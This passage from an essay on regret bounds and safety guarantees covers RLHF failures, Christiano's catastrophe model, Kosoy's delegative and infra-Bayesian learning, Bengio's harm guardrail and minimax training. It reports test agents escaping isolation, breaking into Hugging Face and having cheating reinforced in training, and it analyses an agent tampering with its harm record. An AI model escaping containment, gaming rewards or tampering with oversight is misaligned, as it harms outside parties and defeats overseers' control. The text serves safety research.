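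These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes a data distribution unsafe, even if training would be very unlikely to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues accept that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The theorems show that a low test error alone can't guarantee safety, but they don't estimate how often RLHF fails.

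Online training partly solves this problem. Once the chatbot starts giving harmful answers full of emoji, those answers become common in the new data, and correct human ratings would expose the reward model's mistake. The harm is then limited to the answers the chatbot gives before retraining corrects it, which is acceptable if the stakes are low. But if the raters make the same mistake as the reward model, the new data will confirm it.

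Developers can also search for such errors before deployment. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses an adversary to find comparisons that a preference model judges wrongly, so people can label them. The experiments used small models and simple tasks, with an artificial standard of correctness. The paper leaves open whether correcting the errors makes the preference model more robust.

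### Scoring catastrophe separately

Christiano has proposed a different model of learning for situations where a few mistakes could be fatal. An agent interacts with its environment in episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and a single catastrophic episode counts as immediate failure. Two numbers describe the agent's performance: the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. Unlike in a regret bound, high reward can't compensate for a catastrophe.

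The agent needs outside help in this model too. For any sequence of observations and actions it imagines during training, it can ask an oracle, such as a human reviewer, whether that sequence would be catastrophic. It can't ask during a real episode, because there is no time to wait for an answer, whereas the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work answers questions during the run.

Before each real episode, an idealised version of the method searches all possible environments for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, it trains the agent on that case with a reward of −1 and searches again. Mistakes during this training do no lasting harm, so the agent can learn from them in the ordinary way. Christiano argues that the process must end if the agent learns competently, since each imagined catastrophe helps it learn a policy that avoids catastrophes.

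A complete search would take exponentially long, so a practical version would replace it with an adversary that learns to produce dangerous situations. Finding no catastrophe this way is weaker evidence than finding none in a complete search. If an agent played 300 million independent games against a fixed adversary without a catastrophe, this would give 95% confidence that the chance per game is below about one in 100 million, the level needed for a total risk of 1% over a million decisions. That bound wouldn't cover dangerous situations that the adversary never produces but the real environment does. Christiano doesn't think adversarial training can work on its own.

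The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. No policy could do this if the oracle judged only outcomes, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does. Christiano's oracle is meant to report a catastrophe only when the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. A human reviewer may not recognise such a decision by a powerful system, so Christiano suggests having a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent review the decisions instead.

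In another version of the model, the agent finishes training before deployment, and catastrophes during training carry no penalty. This is reasonable only if their effects stay inside the training environment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents had already reached the internet during training in May, and that one training run behind the main model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. Neither OpenAI nor METR claimed a regret theorem for these systems, but the incident is evidence that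 losses during training and testing can reach the outside world.

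## Alignment arguments that rest on a class of possible worlds

Some alignment arguments start from a class of possible environments and prove that an AI system does well in all of them. Some of these proofs hold even when a single mistake can be fatal, unlike low-stakes arguments, which limit how much one mistake can matter. But they apply to the real world only if the real world belongs to the class.

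### Regret as the form of an alignment guarantee

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda treats AI alignment as a problem in the mathematics of learning. She aims for a proof, in the form of a regret bound, that a system will do what people want. In her work on traps, she explains that a sublinear bound makes precise what it means for an agent to learn its environment. Because her definition of regret counts the full loss from a trap, low regret across a class of environments would show both that the learner is competent and that it mostly avoids early traps.

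Kosoy also claims that any reasonable reinforcement learner has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. If she is right, theorems about Bayesian regret apply to all reasonable reinforcement learners, including those that never calculate a probability.

Without the word "natural", the claim would be trivial, because even a learner that always presses the left button has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to that button being safe. A natural prior may still give the actual world so little probability that low Bayesian regret implies no useful bound on regret in that world. The claim is a reason to study regret, but it can't show that a particular system is safe.

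### Delegating decisions to a mentor

No learner can find the safe button in the two-button problem without prior knowledge or help. In delegative reinforcement learning, the help comes from a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. At each step the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the learner sees that action and the next state.

The mentor must never take an action that lowers the reward still achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it must also have a probability greater than some number ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A mentor with ε = 0.1 may choose poorly nearly nine times out of ten, as long as it can always recover.

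The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It then proceeds as follows.

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It plans to keep this policy for τ steps.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that it hasn't discarded. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the learner delegates. Otherwise it acts.
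3. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the τ steps on actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis. When there are none, it delegates.

As long as the learner hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the real mentor might have taken, and these can't lead into a trap. Delegation also produces evidence, because the mentor takes the planned action with a probability above ε under the hypothesis the learner is following, but never takes it under the hypothesis that led to the delegation. If the learner sees the mentor take that action even once, it can rule out the second hypothesis.

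In the two-button problem with the option to wait for a reward of 0.5, suppose the mentor presses the safe button 10% of the time and otherwise waits. The learner delegates until the mentor presses it, which takes ten steps on average. Waiting for nine of those steps loses 4.5 points, compared with an expected regret of 500,000 for a learner without help.

Kosoy proves that the learner's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant times

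η·N + t/τ + √((1 − γ)·τ·ln N/η) + (1 − γ)·τ·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η².

Here γ is the discount factor, A is the number of actions and t measures how bad a non-fatal error can be. The first term covers the chance that the learner discards the true hypothesis. Each discarded hypothesis has a probability below η of being true, and the learner can discard at most N − 1, so the total chance is below η·N. A smaller η lowers this chance but increases the last two terms, because the learner then needs more evidence before it discards a hypothesis.

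With the best choice of η and τ, normalised regret in every one of the N environments is at most of order

(N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(t + 1))^(1/4)·(1 − γ)^(1/4).

The regret bound goes to zero as the learner plans further ahead, even though the environments contain traps and never reset. If the planning period 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls to a tenth of its value, and the typical number of delegations rises only about tenfold.

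Normalised regret never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, and ignoring the constant, this requires a planning period of more than about 345 million steps. The bound reaches 0.01 at about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, it falls below 1 only when the planning period exceeds about 10²¹ steps. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions instead of the number of hypotheses.

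Delegating every decision would avoid traps but wouldn't give low regret. For example, if every action is safe, a mentor that acts at random meets both conditions, but a learner that always delegates to it never improves.

### A catastrophe that the mentor can't prevent alone

The first condition on the mentor is hard to meet when danger comes from outside. If every step of delay carries some risk of a permanent disaster, any action except the best countermeasure lowers the reward achievable in the long run. The mentor would have to be able to prevent the disaster without help, in which case people would have little need for the learner.

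Kosoy has another version of the theorem for this case. It divides the states into safe ones, where the mentor must meet the original condition, and dangerous ones, where the mentor's actions may lose some long-run value. The regret bound also depends on how quickly a disaster tends to strike and how long the best policy needs to remove the danger. Under some conditions, the learner prevents the disaster with probability close to 1, even though the mentor alone would fail with probability close to 1.

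Suppose that removing the danger takes ten correct actions in a row, and that each step until then has a 0.1% chance of disaster. A mentor that chooses correctly 30% of the time would need about 240,000 steps on average, so disaster would almost certainly come first. A learner that could work out the ten actions from 100 delegations would finish after 110 steps, with a total risk of about 10%.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

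Both versions assume realizability for the mentor as well as the environment. Suppose both buttons are traps and only waiting is safe, so the mentor always waits. The learner considers only two worlds. In the first, the mentor waits 80% of the time and otherwise presses left. In the second, the mentor waits 90% of the time and otherwise presses right.

Every time the mentor waits, the second world becomes more probable relative to the first, although both are false. With η = 0.01, the learner discards the first world after 40 delegations. No remaining hypothesis counts against the right button, so the learner soon presses it and enters a trap, even though the mentor never made a mistake.

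Kosoy has acknowledged that one of her bounds of this kind guarantees nothing when realizability fails. This is a serious limitation for a system that acts in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a complete description of that world would be far more complex than anything the agent could compute.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

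Kosoy's reply is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis need not describe the whole environment. It builds on credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that the full theory goes beyond credal sets, because its basic objects combine a probability measure with a numerical offset.

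In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) illustrates credal sets with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Whether the bet is on red or black, people usually value a $100 bet on the first urn more than the same bet on the second. No single probability of red explains this, because the two bets on the second urn would then be worth $100 in total, the same as the two bets on the first. A credal set explains it by allowing a range of probabilities. If the probability of drawing red from the second urn may be anything from 30% to 70%, and a person values each bet by its worst case, both bets on that urn are worth $30, compared with $50 for each bet on the first.

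In a bandit, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. Whenever the learner takes the action, the environment may use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of an action is its lowest expected reward over the set, and regret compares the learner with the action whose value is highest:

regret = T·(highest value of any action) − (learner's expected total reward in the least favourable environment that the hypothesis allows).

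Suppose a standard treatment cures between 55% and 65% of patients, depending on conditions nobody can predict, and a new treatment cures between 30% and 90%. The standard treatment has the higher worst case, so the benchmark is 550,000 recoveries among a million patients. If the standard treatment cures 60%, a learner that always uses it gets 600,000 recoveries, 50,000 more than the benchmark.

The learner could therefore fail another 50,000 patients and still match the comparison policy. Because the learner can build up such a lead, Markov's inequality doesn't turn a bound on this regret into a limit on catastrophe. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. It is reasonable to accept the easier comparison because, according to a result that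 Appel and Kosoy cite, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length for some Markov decision processes with set-valued transitions.

Adding more precise hypotheses can recover some of the guarantee lost by using a vague one. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that low regret against all of them requires the learner to do about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis supports. If the learner also considers the hypothesis that the new treatment cures between 85% and 95% of patients, and this is true, settling for the standard treatment's 55% no longer gives low regret.

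### Learning from a partial description

Ordinary Bayesian updating needs a single probability for each observation, and a credal set doesn't provide one. Appel and Kosoy replace it with a method that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the learner's current predictions. When the odds for an action fall outside a hypothesis's credal set, its bettor bets against them. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit steadily from such odds, but total wealth is constant, so the odds can't stay far outside a true hypothesis's set for long. The bound on total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

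Another bettor profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward. The market needs this pessimist because a vague hypothesis can be compatible with overly optimistic predictions. For example, if a true hypothesis specifies only that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, and the action earns 0.8, then a prediction of 0.9 is compatible with the hypothesis but still too high.

Kosoy's 2024 theorem covers credal sets defined by linear equations. Its regret bounds grow like √T, ignoring logarithms, as in ordinary bandits. In one of her examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month and tracks three symptoms. Studies have established how the doses affect the first and third symptoms, except for five numbers that vary between patients. The second symptom follows no known pattern. Each hypothesis fixes the five numbers and leaves the second symptom unspecified.

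The constants make the bound far too large for this use. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the general parameter values Kosoy gives for problems of this type, her bound on regret over a million months is about 4 billion, but no doctor could lose more than 2 million. The bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after more than ten trillion months. Appel and Kosoy's bound for the same class grows in proportion to the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, rather than the square of that number, which would remove a factor of about ten here.

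They also treat episodic Markov decision processes in which each transition has a credal set. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and M episodes, their regret is of order

H·√(S³·A·M),

when the total reward in an episode is at most about 1. With ten steps, ten states, five actions and a million episodes, this is about 707,000 out of a possible million, before constants and logarithms. An earlier bound grows faster with M but stays lower until about 50 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy add that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the √M rate.

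### What partial hypotheses repair

Partial hypotheses make realizability much more plausible. A household robot can make precise predictions about the objects it moves while assuming only loose limits on what people will do. Neither Kosoy nor Appel and Kosoy require the part left open to stay the same over time, so people may also change their behaviour in response to the robot.

The loose limits still have to be correct. A hypothesis that allows every possible distribution is always true, but its worst case is the lowest possible reward, which every learner at least matches. A designer therefore has to choose between a narrow hypothesis that may be false and a wide one that guarantees little.

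Traps make this choice impossible in the bandit setting. An action's credal set must contain whatever the environment does at any time, including after a disaster. If pressing one button can reduce the reward of every later action to 0, then 0 must be a possible expected reward for every action. The comparison score then drops to 0, so a learner that presses the button immediately has no regret.

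Episodes don't solve the problem, for the same reasons that ordinary episodic bounds don't. Kosoy hopes later work will extend her framework to environments with lasting state. Her algorithm also follows the principle of optimism, which leads a learner to press a button in the two-button problem.

### A run-time check on the probability of harm

Delegative learning treats an action as unsafe if it would be unsafe under any plausible hypothesis. The same idea can limit harm directly, without a regret bound. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action shortly before an AI system takes it. The guardrail keeps a probability for each of many theories about the world and rejects an action if harm is too likely under a plausible theory.

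The theories can be compared to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. Acting on the most worried member's estimate would never understate the risk, but the committee can ignore some members because their theories fit the data so badly.

The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by current probability, highest first. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then estimates the risk as the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. Here is an example for one proposed action.

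| Theory's current probability | Chance of harm under it | Kept at α = 0.1? | Kept at α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 0.08 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | no | no |

At α = 0.1 the estimate is 1%, and at α = 0.05 it is 90%. The average over all four theories is about 8%, so a guardrail with too large an α can be less cautious than a plain average.

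Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ·(prior probability of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The data don't have to be independent, so the result covers an agent whose own decisions affect what it sees. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's probability, which can't rise on average as data arrive. By an argument like Markov's inequality, the chance that the true theory ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. If it stays above that level, the guardrail always keeps it.

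This gives a safety guarantee of the kind that a regret bound usually can't provide. If the guardrail rejects every action with an estimated risk above C, then

P(any harm in T decisions) ≤ δ + T·C.

With a million decisions, δ = 0.005 and C = 5 × 10⁻⁹, the total risk is at most 1%. This bound assumes that doing nothing is safe when the guardrail rejects every action.

The prior probability of the truth matters here too, though differently than it does for Bayesian regret. If that probability is 0.01, α has to be below 0.00005, and if it is one in a million, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹. A prior that gives the truth little probability needn't make harm more likely if the designer sets α low enough. But with a lower α, the guardrail keeps more far-fetched theories and rejects more actions that are safe. The designer also can't calculate the required α without knowing the prior probability of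 the truth.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten actions, each described by ten binary features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward, and the agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which mimics a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and they ran each setting for 10,000 episodes.

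With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that uses the average probability of harm over all theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

The theorem applies only to the most cautious guardrails, those with a very small α. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. At larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true chance of harm was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

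Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the limit on risk, C, was too high at 0.1. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking a 10% risk of explosion at every step would have a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, no positive α meets the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. With independent data, the guardrail's probabilities then concentrate on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. Those theories can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a harm that has never happened. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and hope to find bounds that need only partial theories. Kosoy uses credal sets for the same purpose.

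They consider one such error in detail. An agent might interfere with the mechanism that records harm. Until it does, the data can't distinguish the theory "harm has occurred" from "the record shows harm". A guardrail with a small enough α is likely to keep both theories, so it can reject the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the theory about the record, which is wrong.

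### Minimax regret and goal misgeneralization

Another way to use a class of worlds is to train an agent on the ones where it does worst. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, the CoinRun agent ignored the coin and ran to the wall.

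Their analysis concerns a finished policy, not the losses during learning, which do no lasting harm in a simulator. Training uses a set of "levels", such as mazes with different layouts. A policy's regret in a level is the difference between the best policy's expected return there and its own.

Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A policy that always runs to that corner gets the full return of 1 in those mazes and may get nothing in the rest. Its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce it. If the cheese is always elsewhere after deployment, the policy could fail every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version of this result, in which the share of training levels where such a policy can fail is no larger than the allowed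 shortfall in average return.

Minimax training instead minimizes a policy's highest regret across all levels. The corner policy has a regret of 1 in some mazes, so it no longer comes close to the best score. The theorem states that if a policy is within ε of the minimax optimum, its expected return is within ε of the best possible under every distribution over the levels, regardless of the training distribution.

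The proof is short because the policy observes which level it is in. A single policy can therefore act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. Without that information, the bound increases by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid, which is half the return in the two-button problem.

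Even the full guarantee limits only the average regret within each level. If the best policy always earns 1 and a catastrophe reduces the return to 0, an ε of 0.001 allows one catastrophe in every 1,000 episodes.

### How well regret-based training works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on randomly generated levels with two methods that search for high-regret levels. The simpler method stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly changes stored levels to produce similar ones. The experiments used small grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

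In the cheese task, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. All the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1%, and some at lower shares. In a second task, where a dish usually marks where the cheese is, ordinary training succeeded at about 1%, and regret-based training succeeded at lower shares.

In the third task, the agent has to collect keys and open chests, and it may learn to collect more keys than it can use. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on this task when it had to estimate regret from experience. It treated the highest return the agent had achieved in a level as the best possible. In the levels that would reveal excess key collection, chests are rare and the agent seldom did well by chance, so ACCEL underestimated regret and overlooked those levels.

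When ACCEL instead received the exact best return, computed by a separate program, it learned the right goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Such a program is available for a small maze but not for most realistic tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that more capable AI systems will also be better at finding levels with high regret, so the method might improve as the danger grows, but only if estimates of regret improve too.

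The theorem depends on two further assumptions. One is that the reward is correct in the revealing levels, but designers are most likely to specify it wrongly in rare situations. If it is wrong there, a search for high regret may concentrate training on the faulty cases.

Training must also be able to reach every kind of level that matters after deployment. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, ACCEL could learn the right goal only if its random changes could move the cheese. A maze that no change can produce lies outside the class, and low regret inside the class implies nothing about how the agent behaves in that maze. For situations that nobody can create before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert.
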